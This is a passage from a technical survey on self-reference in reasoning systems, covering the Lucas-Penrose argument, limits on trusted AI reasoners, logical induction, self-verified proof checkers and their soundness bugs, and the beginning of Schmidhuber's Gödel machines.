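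Lucas replied that a version of mechanism that does not specify the machine is emptied "of all content". The theorems about knowing agents show why this reply is too hasty. Gödel noted in his 1951 lecture that if some unknown program lists everything an idealised mathematician can prove, and all of it is true, then there are arithmetical questions that no human reasoning could ever settle. The program would be sound, so by the first theorem it would leave some true sentence unproved. The mathematician could not prove that sentence either, and could not refute it, because it is true.

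Gödel put this as a disjunction: either no program matches the idealised mind, or some arithmetical problems are absolutely unsolvable. He believed the first alternative and rejected the second, but claimed to have established only the disjunction. Koellner supports that restraint with a system called EAT, which has the axioms of PA and of K, including known factivity, and a word "true" for sentences that do not contain that word. EAT proves Gödel's disjunction. It also proves that there is no program e for which the idealised mind knows "I am program e". But Reinhardt showed that EAT is consistent with the mind being a program, so EAT cannot prove that it isn't one. By Carlson's theorem, the mind may even know that it is some program.

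Lucas and Penrose are therefore right about a weaker claim, that mathematicians, in Penrose's words, "are not using a knowably sound algorithm". Their mistake is to infer that mathematicians use no algorithm. According to a conversation that Hao Wang recorded, Gödel saw that if a computer were equivalent to mathematical intuition, we would not know its exact specification or would not know that it works correctly. Reinhardt's theorem proves that a machine cannot know both of these things about itself, and the constructions of Carlson and Alexander show that it can know either one without the other.

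Koellner's result does not exclude every argument against mechanism. Someone might justify stronger axioms than those of EAT, although Koellner doubts that Lucas or Penrose used any. In 1994 Penrose published a new argument that requires a notion of truth for sentences that contain the word "true". EAT has no such notion, and Koellner treats that argument separately.

### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

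A recent theorem gives the human observer the assumption that the Lucas–Penrose argument lacks. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, presented at the computer science conference FORC in 2026, consider an AI system A that either answers a question or abstains. They use three definitions:

- A is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer. It may abstain as often as it likes.
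- A group of people trusts A if everyone in the group assumes that A is accurate.
- A is a human-level reasoning system if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, A solves it with a probability above zero.

They prove that no system can have all three properties. In the main case, A examines a program and may answer that it stops on every input. The proof uses a program whose text contains A's code, and whose input is another program P and a record r:

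```
if r is a valid record of A examining P
   and ends with the answer "P stops on every input":
       run P on the input (P, r)
       output something different from the result
otherwise:
       stop
```

Call this program H. If A is accurate, H stops on every input, because it runs P only after A has correctly answered that P always stops. Now suppose A answers that H always stops, and let r be the record. On the input (H, r), H has to output something different from its own output on that input, which is impossible for a program that stops. So an accurate A never answers that H always stops, although people who assume A is accurate can prove that H does.

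Panigrahy and Sharan state that A can never give this answer, but they omit a necessary condition, that A is accurate. A system that approves every program also approves H, and H then calls itself forever. The theorem is unaffected because it already assumes accuracy.

Humans have an advantage only because they assume that A is accurate. Without that assumption, they can prove only that if A is accurate, then H always stops. A program could prove this too. If A also assumed that it is accurate, it would conclude that H always stops, and that conclusion would make it inaccurate. This is the conflict between knowing one's code and knowing one's factivity, with H in place of D.

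The observer need not be human. A second machine that assumes A is accurate can solve the problem about H as easily as a person can. If a program described everything a person would ever answer, we could build a version of H for that person. The theorem therefore distinguishes a reasoner from observers who assume it is accurate, whether each is a human or a machine. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that human reasoning is strictly superior, and they distinguish their result from the Lucas–Penrose argument. They also note that a new version of A could learn the answer about H, but would then face a new H built from its own code.

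The definition of trust is also weaker than "provably" suggests. Trust may rest on a proof, successful tests or both, and Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that it may be mistaken. If a group trusts A because A passed a million tests, its "proof" that H always stops is no more certain than those tests. If A only reports what it can prove in PA, trusting it amounts to believing that what PA proves about programs is true. The group's extra knowledge then comes from a reflection principle for PA.

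The result does not depend on unlimited searches, because a version of it holds with a time limit. For any number N, a program can run A to check whether that same program stops within N steps. The program stops if A outputs no, and otherwise runs forever. If A is accurate, the program does not stop within N steps, and people who trust A can prove this in a few lines however large N is. But if A output the correct answer, no, much sooner than N steps, the program would stop in time and make that answer wrong. So A must abstain or take almost as long as running the program for N steps.

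Panigrahy and Sharan also replace accuracy with a weaker condition, calibration. A may now answer at random, but if it answers "halts" with probability p, the program must halt with a probability within 0.25 of p. They construct a program that runs A on the program's own text many times to estimate p, then runs for ever if p seems to be above one half and halts otherwise. If A is calibrated and always finishes, it never answers "halts" for this program, although the program halts with probability at least 0.99.

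## Probabilities and revisable beliefs in place of proofs

The argument that a reasoning program's output belongs to a formal system assumes that the program never retracts a sentence. Putnam's *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski* (1965) asked which questions a program can answer if it may change its answer finitely many times and need not signal when it has finished. E. Mark Gold's *Limiting Recursion*, on the same idea, appeared in the same journal issue.

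### Answers that may change

A program that can revise its answers can eventually answer every halting question correctly. Given a program p, it prints "p never halts" and then runs p. If p halts, it prints "p halts". It changes its answer at most once, and its last answer is always correct. But if p never halts, someone watching the output never learns that the first answer is final.

Turing's argument still applies to such procedures, but it produces a temporary mistake instead of a contradiction. Let g be any procedure that eventually settles on the right output about whether each program halts. By Kleene's recursion theorem, some program q runs g on q's own text and halts as soon as g outputs "q never halts". If g never gave that output, q would run forever and g would end up wrong. So g must output "q never halts", which makes q halt, and g must then change its output to "q halts".

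Godziszewski's *Experimental Logic as a Model of Developement of Mathematical Knowledge* describes a similar procedure that settles whether a theory is consistent. It starts with the answer "consistent", generates the theory's proofs one after another, and changes its answer if it finds a contradiction. If PA is consistent, the procedure is right about PA from the start. But it would also answer "consistent" for an inconsistent theory until it found the contradiction, so that answer is only a default and isn't evidence of consistency.

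Putnam proved that a program can settle a property of numbers by this method if and only if a program with a halting oracle could decide it. He also showed that, with a fixed limit on the number of changes of answer, a program can settle only properties built from computably enumerable ones using "and", "or" and "not". The method cannot settle which programs halt on all inputs. It also cannot settle which arithmetical sentences are true, because an arithmetical formula can define the program's final answers, and by Tarski's theorem no such formula defines arithmetical truth.

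### A complete theory that contains falsehoods

Trial and error can nevertheless produce a complete theory. The procedure goes down a list of all arithmetical sentences at each stage. It accepts each sentence unless the proofs checked so far derive a contradiction from that sentence, PA and the choices made for earlier sentences on the list, in which case it accepts the negation. The choice for the first sentence changes at most once. After that choice is final, the choice for the second sentence changes at most once more, and so on down the list. If PA is consistent, the final choices form a consistent theory that contains PA and decides every arithmetical sentence.

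The first incompleteness theorem does not rule this out, because no program can list the theorems of this theory without ever retracting one. But the theory need not be true. If PA is consistent and ¬Con(PA) is at the top of the list, the procedure permanently accepts this false sentence, because it never leads to a contradiction.

Logicians have studied more refined rules for revising a theory. In *Trial and Error Mathematics I*, Amidei, Pianigiani and colleagues (2016) extend Roberto Magari's "dialectical systems" to better reflect how mathematicians revise their assumptions, and prove that Putnam's procedures can produce any result the extended systems can. According to a later abstract, *Trial and error mathematics*, one variant reaches a completion of PA that two others cannot.

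### Jeroslow's theorem

Robert Jeroslow used trial and error to define a notion of proof in *Experimental logics and Δ⁰₂-theories* (1975). An experimental logic H is a computable rule that determines, for each time t, which texts count as justifications of which sentences. As Godziszewski presents the definitions:

- A sentence is recurring if, however late the time, some text still counts as a justification of it at a later time.
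- A sentence is stable if, from some time on, one and the same text always counts as a justification of it.
- The theorems of H are its recurring sentences, and H is convergent if all of them are stable.

Jeroslow proved that if H is consistent and convergent, and its theorems include those of PA and are closed under logical inference, then some true Π1 sentence is not a theorem of H. A slightly simplified version of Godziszewski's proof starts from a sentence D that PA proves equivalent to "D is not recurring in H".

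Suppose D is a theorem of H. Since H is convergent, some text y counts as a justification of D at every time from some time t on. For these particular values of y and t, this is a true Π1 sentence. If H proved that sentence, H would also prove that D is recurring, and hence ¬D, so H would be inconsistent.

Suppose instead that D is not a theorem. Then there is a time n after which no text counts as a justification of D, and the statement that no text does so after n is again a true Π1 sentence. If H proved this statement, H would also prove that D is not recurring, and hence would prove D, contrary to the assumption.

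In both cases, H reaches a final verdict on D but cannot prove that the verdict is final. If D is a theorem, H has also permanently accepted a falsehood, since D is equivalent to the claim that D is not recurring.

The second incompleteness theorem does not carry over in the same way. Feferman's unusual description of PA's axioms, read as an experimental logic, gives a counterexample. A PA-proof counts as a justification until an ordered search through the proofs finds a contradiction that follows from the axioms up to the last one the PA-proof uses. If PA is consistent, every proof remains a justification, and the theorems are those of PA. By Feferman's argument, PA also proves that 0 = 1 is not recurring, but this is no more reassuring than his original consistency sentence.

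The Π1 sentences that PA leaves undecided are all true. Godziszewski also shows that no convergent experimental logic has as its theorems exactly what follows from PA together with all of these sentences, because those consequences include every true Π1 sentence. He concludes that undecided sentences are not "algorithmically learnable", which overstates the result, since it concerns only what follows from PA and these sentences together. A procedure can settle which Π1 sentences are undecided in PA, changing its answer at most once for each.

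### A language with its own probability function

A probability might indicate how likely a program is to retract an answer, which a plain "yes" or "no" doesn't. Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found at a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) workshop in Berkeley that probabilities also offer a way around Tarski's theorem. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) states that a language cannot contain its own truth predicate but can contain its own "subjective probability" function.

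Add a symbol P for this function to the language of a consistent theory T. An assignment of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the ordinary laws of probability and gives every theorem of T the value 1. Christiano and the others require in addition that, for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b,

```
if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.
```

The system is then certain of every true statement that one of its own probabilities lies strictly between two bounds, however close the bounds are. It need not be certain of the probability's exact value.

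The difference matters for a sentence D that T proves equivalent to "P(D) < 0.3", or in words, "you assign me a probability below 30%". There are three cases:

1. If P(D) is below 0.3, the system is certain that it is below 0.3. That is D itself, so P(D) = 1, a contradiction.
2. If P(D) is above 0.3, the system is certain that it is above 0.3 and so that D is false. Then P(D) = 0, another contradiction.
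3. If P(D) is exactly 0.3, the system is certain that P(D) lies between 0.29 and 0.31, between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and so on. But it need not be certain on which side of 0.3 the value lies. It can give a probability of 30% to "P(D) is below 0.3" and 70% to "P(D) is 0.3 or more". Since D is equivalent to "P(D) is below 0.3", this makes P(D) = 0.3, and there is no contradiction.

A system that was also certain that P(D) is exactly 0.3 would refute D and have to give it probability 0. The margin of error avoids this, and it can be infinitesimal, meaning positive but smaller than 1/n for every natural number n. In the possibilities where D holds, P(D) is below 0.3 by such an amount. Theories have models with infinitesimals for the same reason that PA has models with nonstandard numbers.

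The condition also implies a converse. If the system assigns positive probability to "P(φ) is at least a and at most b", that statement is true. Otherwise P(φ) would lie outside those bounds, and the system would assign probability 1 to that fact and therefore probability 0 to the statement.

The proof that a suitable P exists uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. The proof pairs each coherent assignment with all the coherent assignments that give probability 1 to the true bounds on the first assignment's values, and the theorem guarantees that some assignment is paired with itself. The proof gives no method for calculating such an assignment.

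No program can calculate a coherent assignment for a theory that contains PA, even to within 1/4. If one could, we could use it to solve the consistent guessing problem, which no program can solve. For any program p, we would answer 1 if the estimate of P("p prints 1") was above one half, and 0 otherwise.

*How to Express Self-Referential Probability* follows Kripke's treatment of truth instead. For some sentences, the resulting theory may establish only that the probability is at least 0 and at most 1.

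### A market in mathematical sentences

A program can still approach coherent probabilities step by step. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues give an algorithm that does this and describe it as a stock market. Each day the algorithm sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so the price serves as the probability of φ. Meanwhile, a slower process publishes theorems of T. For example, by day n it may have published every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

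A trader is a program that decides each day which shares to buy and sell. It may look at all prices up to and including that day's, but its running time on day n must stay below some polynomial in n. Each assignment of "true" and "false" to the sentences gives the trader's holdings a value. Only assignments that respect "and", "or" and "not" and make the published theorems true are counted. The trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed loss but rise without limit. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no such trader exploits.

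Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share every day. Until a proof appears, the shares might be worthless, so the trader risks what it has spent. After that, every share is worth $1, and the trader gains 50 cents a day forever. The market is therefore not a logical inductor.

A trader can also profit from sentences that T never decides. If T proves "φ or ψ", but neither φ nor ψ, a trader can buy ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents. That costs $5, and once "φ or ψ" is proved, the shares are worth at least $10 in total, because at least one of the two sentences must be true.

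Self-reference would make it impossible to set prices if traders could react abruptly to them. For example, a trader could buy the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" when it costs less than 50 cents and sell it otherwise, which would be profitable at any price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require that the amounts traders buy and sell vary continuously with the prices. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between. Each day, the algorithm combines a growing number of traders into one large trader and looks for prices at which that trader has nothing to gain.

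### What the prices settle on

The price of every sentence converges. If it kept moving between, say, 40 and 60 cents, a trader could exploit the market by repeatedly buying low and selling high. The limits form a coherent assignment of probabilities, with 1 for every theorem of T and 0 for every sentence T refutes.

If T is consistent, the limit for an undecided sentence φ is strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose the limit were 0, and a trader with one dollar bought a share when the price dropped below 1/2, another when it dropped below 1/4, another below 1/8, and so on. The trader would accumulate unlimited shares without spending more than its dollar. Since T does not refute φ, at least one admissible assignment always makes φ true, and each share is worth $1 under that assignment. The trader would therefore exploit the market. The same argument for ¬φ shows that the limit is not 1.

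In the limit, a logical inductor becomes certain of exactly the theorems of T. It therefore never becomes certain of a Gödel sentence of T, and unlike the trial-and-error completion of PA, it never permanently accepts either side of a question that T leaves undecided.

No program can calculate how long to wait until a given price is within 1/4 of its limit. With such a program, we could wait that long, read off the price, and so calculate a coherent assignment to within 1/4, which is impossible. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that a logical inductor remains a logical inductor if its prices are changed arbitrarily on finitely many days, so the prices on any particular day, or even on all of the first million days, could be nonsense.

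The guarantees for long sequences of sentences are more informative. If a program can quickly write down a series of theorems, the probability that the inductor assigns to the nth theorem on day n approaches 1, however long the proofs are. For example, suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but T cannot prove this in general. T can still prove it for each input, because a proof can trace the program's run on that input. The inductor's probability for the nth case on day n approaches 1 as n grows, possibly long before that run would finish. If no efficient method predicts certain remote digits of π, then while such a digit is still too remote to compute, the inductor's probability that it is a 7 approaches 1/10.

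### Consistency up to a bound

The result about series of theorems applies to consistency. Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows, and for each n consider the sentence "no proof of 0 = 1 in T has f(n) or fewer symbols". The sentence is short, and if T is consistent, T can prove it by checking every proof up to that length. The probability the inductor assigns to the nth sentence on day n therefore approaches 1 as n grows. An inductor based on PA becomes equally confident in the corresponding sentences about ZFC if ZFC is consistent.

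On consistent theories, a program that trusts every theory until someone finds a contradiction would do as well as a logical inductor, as Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge. But a logical inductor also does well on inconsistent theories. If a program can quickly write down a series of them, the probability that the inductor assigns on day n to "the nth theory is inconsistent" approaches 1 as n grows, even if the shortest contradictions are far too long to find by day n.

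If T is 1-consistent, it neither proves nor refutes Con(T), so the price of Con(T) converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, and the logical induction criterion does not require that value to be high. Some of the truth assignments used to calculate a trader's gains make Con(T) false, as in a model where a nonstandard number codes a proof of a contradiction, and no theorem of T rules them out. Artemov's selector proofs do not prove Con(T) within T either.

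No computable method for assigning probabilities with coherent limits can approach certainty in every true Π1 sentence, a general claim whose instances can each be checked, as more instances pass the check. If the probability of every true Π1 sentence approached 1, the limits would also be correct about the output of any program that uses a halting oracle, because a finite run depends on finitely many facts about which programs halt. A program with the same oracle can estimate the limits, since it can find out whether a probability will ever again change by more than a given amount. It could then solve the consistent guessing problem for programs of its own kind, which is impossible by the usual argument.

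The user can still add Con(PA) as an assumption. If we condition a logical inductor based on PA on Con(PA), we get a logical inductor based on PA + Con(PA). If PA is sound, the new inductor leaves the consistency of PA + Con(PA) open, just as that theory itself does. Conditioning on ¬Con(PA) also gives a logical inductor, based on PA + ¬Con(PA), so the method gives no reason to choose Con(PA) over its negation.

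The halting results show a similar division. If p never halts but T cannot prove it, the limiting price of "p halts" is above 0. Yet for every computable f, the price on day n of "p halts within f(n) steps" approaches 0.

### Beliefs about its own beliefs

A logical inductor is a program, so if T contains enough arithmetic, sentences of T can describe the inductor's prices. For any sequence of sentences that a program can generate quickly, the inductor eventually assigns nearly correct prices to claims about each sentence's price on the current day. If that price is at least some margin away from both a and b, the price of the claim "it lies between a and b" approaches 1 when the claim is true and 0 when it is false. The margin can shrink to zero as the days pass. Like the reflection condition of 2013, this guarantee excludes the exact boundary.

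The 30% sentence now has a version for each day n, called D_n, which is equivalent to "the price of D_n on day n is below 30 cents". Traders would buy if the price were clearly below 30 cents, because the share would be worth $1, and sell if it were clearly above, because the share would be worthless. The price on day n therefore approaches 30 cents as n grows, and ends up so close that no trader can tell which side it is on. The proportion of true sentences among the first n comes arbitrarily close to 30% again and again. T can settle any D_n by recomputing the price for day n, and the price of D_n then moves to $0 or $1.

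A logical inductor also learns to trust its later beliefs more than its present ones. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) call this "strong trust" in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. It is much weaker than a reflection principle, which by Löb's theorem a consistent T cannot prove for itself. The inductor expects its later prices to be more accurate, but it isn't certain that a sentence with a high later price is true. This weaker trust may still be of interest for agents that modify themselves.

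Garrabrant and colleagues prove these properties from outside T, assuming that T is consistent, so someone who doubts T gets no new reason to trust it. They call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm uses its computing time inefficiently and cannot choose which questions to work on.

### Estimates that a new argument can overturn

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, propose a different replacement for a proof checker, called a heuristic estimator. This is an efficient program that takes a quantity, such as the number of primes in a range, and a set of arguments about it, and always returns a best guess. Further arguments may change that guess.

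Much of this reasoning treats two facts as independent until someone finds a connection. A number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, there would be about N/(ln N)² pairs of twin primes up to N, and infinitely many overall with probability 1. Known connections raise the estimate by about 30%. But the same reasoning also predicts, with probability 1, infinitely many pairs of primes x and x + 1, until someone notices that one of the two numbers is always even. So a conclusion given probability 1 here can still be overturned later.

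Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have, but they know of no estimator that has all six. Three of them are respecting proofs, respecting the linearity of averages, and ignoring irrelevant arguments. An estimator with these three properties would trust itself in a limited sense. Suppose it estimates a quantity X as c and is then given, as a further argument, a proof that it output c. If that proof is irrelevant to X, its estimate of X remains c, so its estimate of its own error, X − c, is 0. It predicts no error on average, though its estimate of X may still be wrong.

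The exception is a quantity that depends on the estimate. The recursion theorem lets us define X as 1 if the estimator's output for X, given certain arguments, is below one half, and 0 otherwise. A proof of what the output was also proves the value of X. An estimator that respects proofs must then change its estimate to 1 if the output was below one half and to 0 otherwise. By the new estimate, the earlier one was off by at least one half.

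## Proof checkers verified in their own logic

Engineers have used proof checkers to verify the checkers' own source code. A proof assistant is a program that helps people write proofs and checks them. Many proof assistants have a small kernel, the only part allowed to certify a theorem, so errors elsewhere in the program should do no harm. But an error in the kernel can let through a proof of a false statement such as 0 = 1.

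*A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* (Davis, 2009) gives three conditions for trusting a computer-checked proof: we guard against computer mistakes, we have confidence in the logic, and we believe that the program accepts only theorems of that logic. The second incompleteness theorem restricts what a system can prove about the second condition, but not about the third.

### Correct programs and consistent logics

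A proof checker V implements a theory T correctly if every sentence V accepts has a proof in T. Correctness relates the program to the definition of a proof, and T can often prove it. It does not imply that T is consistent. For example, a checker for PA with the added axiom 0 = 1 should accept 0 = 1.

Users also want to know that V never accepts 0 = 1. If T proves that V accepts exactly the theorems of T, then T also proves that "V never accepts 0 = 1" is equivalent to Con(T). A consistent T with enough arithmetic therefore cannot prove either statement.

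### HOL Light

HOL Light is a proof assistant for higher-order logic, or HOL, which has variables for functions and sets as well as for individuals. Its kernel is about 400 lines of the programming language OCaml. Harrison (2006), in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, verified a detailed model of this kernel in HOL Light itself:

1. Describe the kernel's functions and its ten inference rules in HOL.
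2. Construct a collection of sets large enough to interpret every type of object in HOL.
3. Assign each expression a value in these sets, and prove that the inference rules lead only from true sentences to true sentences.
4. Conclude that the rules never prove a false sentence, so the logic is consistent.

The second theorem blocks step 2. HOL starts with a type of truth values and a type of individuals, and has a type of functions from any type to any other. Its axiom of infinity states that there are infinitely many individuals. Without that axiom, a model of HOL needs only one individual, so every type can be finite and all the types together fit inside any infinite set. With the axiom, HOL can prove that an infinite set exists, so it can prove that HOL without the axiom is consistent.

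With the axiom, the types include the individuals, the sets of individuals, the sets of those sets, and so on, each larger than the one before. HOL can prove that each of these exists, but not that some set is larger than all of them. Harrison added an axiom that such a set exists, and used it to prove that full HOL is consistent. Ordinary set theory proves the added axiom, so a stronger system is proving the consistency of a weaker one, as in the sequence of theories above PA. Apart from the size of the sets, the two consistency proofs are almost identical.

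The result without infinity is still useful because, according to Harrison, almost all implementation bugs in HOL provers have involved renaming variables, and these bugs lead to a contradiction whether or not the logic has an axiom of infinity. In HOL, two variables with the same name but different types are different variables. Let x₁ be a variable named x that ranges over truth values, and x₂ a variable named x of an unspecified type. The function that takes x₁ and returns x₂ ignores its input, so HOL proves that applying it to "true" gives x₂. The rules allow us to replace the unspecified type with the type of truth values. If the kernel did this without renaming anything, the two variables would become the same one and the function would return its input. The theorem would then state that "true" equals x for every truth value x, including "false". Harrison proved that the kernel's renaming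 method prevents this.

The model leaves out the rules for defining new constants and types. An early version of HOL had an error in such a rule, so this proof would not have caught it. The model also does not cover OCaml itself. Harrison notes that programs can modify OCaml's strings, which leaves the kernel's data imperfectly protected.

A bug in HOL Light could also have produced a false proof that HOL Light is correct. Harrison thinks it unlikely that a bug nobody had noticed elsewhere would show up only in this proof. HOL Light can also export its proofs to Isabelle/HOL, which has a similar logic but a very different internal design, so it is unlikely to have the same bug.

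### Candle

Ramana Kumar, Magnus Myreen and others later extended Harrison's proof to the rules for definitions, which his model had left out. They also verified a kernel written in CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler. In 2022, Oskar Abrahamsson, Myreen, Kumar and Thomas Sewell presented Candle, a version of HOL Light built on this work, and proved that every theorem its machine code exports is valid in higher-order logic.

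They carried out the proof in HOL4, another proof assistant for HOL, so HOL was again used to reason about itself. Extending the verification from 400 lines of source code to machine code ruled out many possible errors, but the proof that full HOL is consistent still assumes that a suitable collection of sets exists, which HOL4 cannot prove without additional axioms.

Using HOL to show that its own conclusions are true requires a stronger assumption than using it to show that it is consistent. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), who were interested in modelling self-modifying agents, built a reflection principle for HOL by assuming that a large enough type exists. They tried to make this assumption no stronger than the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size that ordinary set theory cannot prove to exist.

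### Milawa

Milawa, which Davis wrote for his doctorate at the University of Texas, becomes more powerful by verifying its own replacements. It starts with a simple proof checker, A, which has a kernel of about 2,000 lines of Lisp and accepts only proofs written out in tiny steps. Checker B allows larger steps, checker C allows still larger ones, and the last checker is a full theorem prover that can search for proofs by itself.

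Before Milawa switches to B, A must check a proof of the following claim:

whenever B accepts a sentence, that sentence has a proof that A would accept.

B then checks the corresponding proof for C, and so on up the chain. Davis used the finished theorem prover to find all these proofs in advance and wrote them out in a form the early checkers could read. The proofs contain about 13,000 theorems and take up 8 gigabytes.

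None of this proves that Milawa's logic is consistent. The claims about B and C are only that A would accept anything the new checkers accept, if given a long enough proof. Every checker could still pass verification if A's logic were inconsistent.

Each switch to a new checker also requires a small amount of trust. When B accepts φ, it follows that φ has an A-proof, but nobody has written that proof down. To assert φ without it, Milawa has to use the reflection rule, which is harmless if the logic is 1-consistent. Milawa avoids the contradiction that arises when a reflection rule covers its own use by comparing every new checker with the same original set of theorems.

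In *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (2014), Myreen and Davis used HOL4, a stronger system, to prove that every theorem of Milawa's logic is true and that the 2,000 lines of Lisp implement the logic correctly. They combined this with Myreen's verified Lisp runtime, which is 7,500 lines of machine code, to prove that Milawa prints only true theorems when run on that runtime. In the journal version, Davis and Myreen (2015) say they believe this is the most comprehensive evidence of a theorem prover's soundness to date. The result still depends on HOL4 and the hardware being correct.

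### MetaCoq

Coq, renamed Rocq in 2025, uses a type theory in which a proof is a program and the sentence it proves is the program's type. Coq checks a proof by checking that the program has that type. This can require computation, because two types that look different may be the same once the programs inside them have run.

MetaCoq is a project to verify a checker for Coq's type theory in Coq. *Touring the MetaCoq Project* (Sozeau, 2021) lists the project's results, including a type checker proved correct and complete, meaning that it accepts all and only the programs that have the right type. *Martin-Löf à la Coq* (2023) notes that the proof assumes normalisation, which means roughly that computation in the type theory always ends.

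If Coq is consistent, it cannot prove normalisation for its own full type theory, because it can prove that normalisation implies consistency, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out a proof of its own consistency. The implication holds because a proof of a contradiction would be a program whose type is False, the type with no members. Under normalisation, that program would finish running and return a member of False, which is impossible.

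MetaCoq needs this assumption even to verify an implementation, because Coq accepts a function only if it always terminates. The type checker runs the programs inside types, so anyone who defines it as a Coq function has to show that those programs terminate.

Coq can prove more about a smaller version of itself than about the full system. Its types come in levels called universes, each containing the types below it. *Towards a Scalable Proof Engine* (2023) reports as folklore that Coq needs at most four extra universes to prove normalisation for a version of Coq with n universes. A proof about Coq with all its universes would have no higher universe to use.

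### Lean4Lean

Lean is a newer proof assistant with a similar type theory and a kernel written in C++. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a second kernel, written in Lean itself with the aim of verifying it. This kernel is fast enough for real use. It checked Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in 59 minutes, compared with 45 for the C++ kernel.

Carneiro could not assume normalisation, as MetaCoq does, because it is false for Lean. Andreas Abel and Thierry Coquand found a program that passes the type checker but can run for ever under Lean's rules for computation. No one can therefore prove that a checker following those rules always stops, though this does not make Lean inconsistent.

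Lean4Lean lets certain functions call one another to a depth of at most 1,000 and reports an error if they exceed it. This limit ensures that the checker always stops, so Lean accepts its definition, and a proof of its correctness only has to cover the cases in which it accepts its input. The limit makes it possible to verify the program without first proving anything that implies the logic is consistent. It may also cause the checker to reject a valid proof, though 1,000 was enough for all of Mathlib.

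Carneiro had earlier argued that Lean 3 is consistent if ZFC remains consistent with any finite number of inaccessible cardinals added. The argument uses axioms stronger than ZFC, and it does not directly apply to Lean 4, whose type theory has new features.

The proof that Lean4Lean implements Lean's logic was far from complete in 2024, for reasons unrelated to Gödel. It depends on the claim that any two types of the same expression are equal under Lean's rules. Carneiro published a proof of this claim in 2019 but later found a mistake in it. That 2019 proof sorts derivations into levels and requires that combining levels i and j gives the larger of the two, but it can give i + j. Carneiro still expects the claim to be true, and the consistency argument does not need it.

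### Errors in kernels

Soundness bugs are occasionally found in kernels. Coq's developers keep a list of critical bugs since version 8.0 that runs to about 800 lines. Researchers found a series of new ones in 2026, some with the help of AI models.

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar produced a false refutation of the Collatz conjecture that Lean accepted. The conjecture is that if we start with any positive whole number, and keep halving even numbers and replacing odd numbers n with 3n + 1, we eventually reach 1. According to the release notes of Lean (2026), the kernel failed to check some parts of nested inductive types, which are defined by placing the new type inside another one, such as a tree defined by a list of smaller trees. The bug made it possible to prove any statement.

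An independent checker, nanoda, did check those parts, but an older version of it had a different bug, and Kumar's proof used both bugs. According to *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, Lean4Lean had the same bug as the official kernel because Carneiro had ported that part of the code from the kernel. His paper had presented the close match between the two programs as an advantage because a proof about one would be strong evidence about the other, but without that proof, matching the kernel closely also meant copying its mistakes.

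A finished verification of Lean4Lean would have exposed this bug. The checker accepted something that Lean's rules do not allow, so a proof that it implements those rules would have failed at the missing check. But in 2024 Carneiro had done little of the theoretical work on inductive types. Lean's developers fixed a later bug in 2026 as well, which nanoda also had, but they believe that Lean4Lean does not have it.

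It is harder to say whether verification would have caught some bugs in Rocq. Its guard checker is supposed to reject recursive definitions that might run forever. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-72705* describes a definition that gets past it by passing a recursive function to another recursive function. This produces a type equal to its own negation, which gives a proof of False in the same way as the liar paradox. Rocq's command for listing a proof's assumptions reports none for this proof.

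Carneiro points out that the MetaCoq verification assumed the guard checker worked instead of proving it. Without an exact definition of which recursive functions the logic allows, there is nothing to compare the checker with. Harrison makes a similar point about HOL, where it is not always clear whether an error is in the logic or the implementation.

OSV's *CVE-2026-72714* (August 2026) reported a simpler mistake. Rocq lets users turn off its universe checks inside one part of a file, but it did not fully turn them back on afterwards. The fault was in the implementation, not the type theory. MetaCoq's proofs would not have revealed it, because they concern a separate checker rather than the OCaml kernel that most people run.

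Other failures occur outside the kernel. Lean can run a compiled program and accept its output as a proof, which is faster than having the kernel do the calculation. Irving (2025), in *Yet another UInt64 miscompilation*, found a calculation for which the kernel gave 18,446,744,073,709,551,615 and the compiled program gave 1, and the two results together gave a proof of False. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) used a bug in a function that cuts up strings to obtain a very short "proof" of the theorem, also without a bug in the kernel. Verifying the kernel's source code does not prevent errors like these. The proofs for Milawa and Candle extend down to machine code to rule out compilation and runtime errors.

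These bugs were errors in software or in the exact statement of a rule, and none involved the large sets or inaccessible cardinals that consistency proofs assume. The second theorem does not stop a system from finding such errors in its own code.

A proof checker with a flaw may accept a faulty proof of its own correctness. MetaRocq, formerly MetaCoq, is a project that proves properties of Rocq in Rocq itself, to help people trust the checker. In 2025, after Rocq's developers had corrected a flaw in its guard checker, the release notes for MetaRocq *v1.4 9.0.1* listed a repair to a proof that had relied on that flaw.

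## Programs that rewrite themselves when they find a proof

Davis planned the order in which Milawa's checkers would replace one another. A program could instead write its own replacements and switch to one whenever it proves that the switch is worthwhile. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes such a program, which may rewrite any part of its code, including the part that searches for proofs.

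### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

A Gödel machine runs two processes. A problem solver, which can be any ordinary learning program, receives inputs from the environment and chooses actions. Meanwhile, a proof searcher looks for a proof that some rewrite would pay off. The designer supplies a utility function, typically the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life, and a formal system with axioms for:

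- how each hardware instruction changes the machine's memory
- the machine's complete initial code, which it can contain for the same reason that a quine can
- what the designer assumes about the environment, including probabilities
- the utility function, including the cost of computing time
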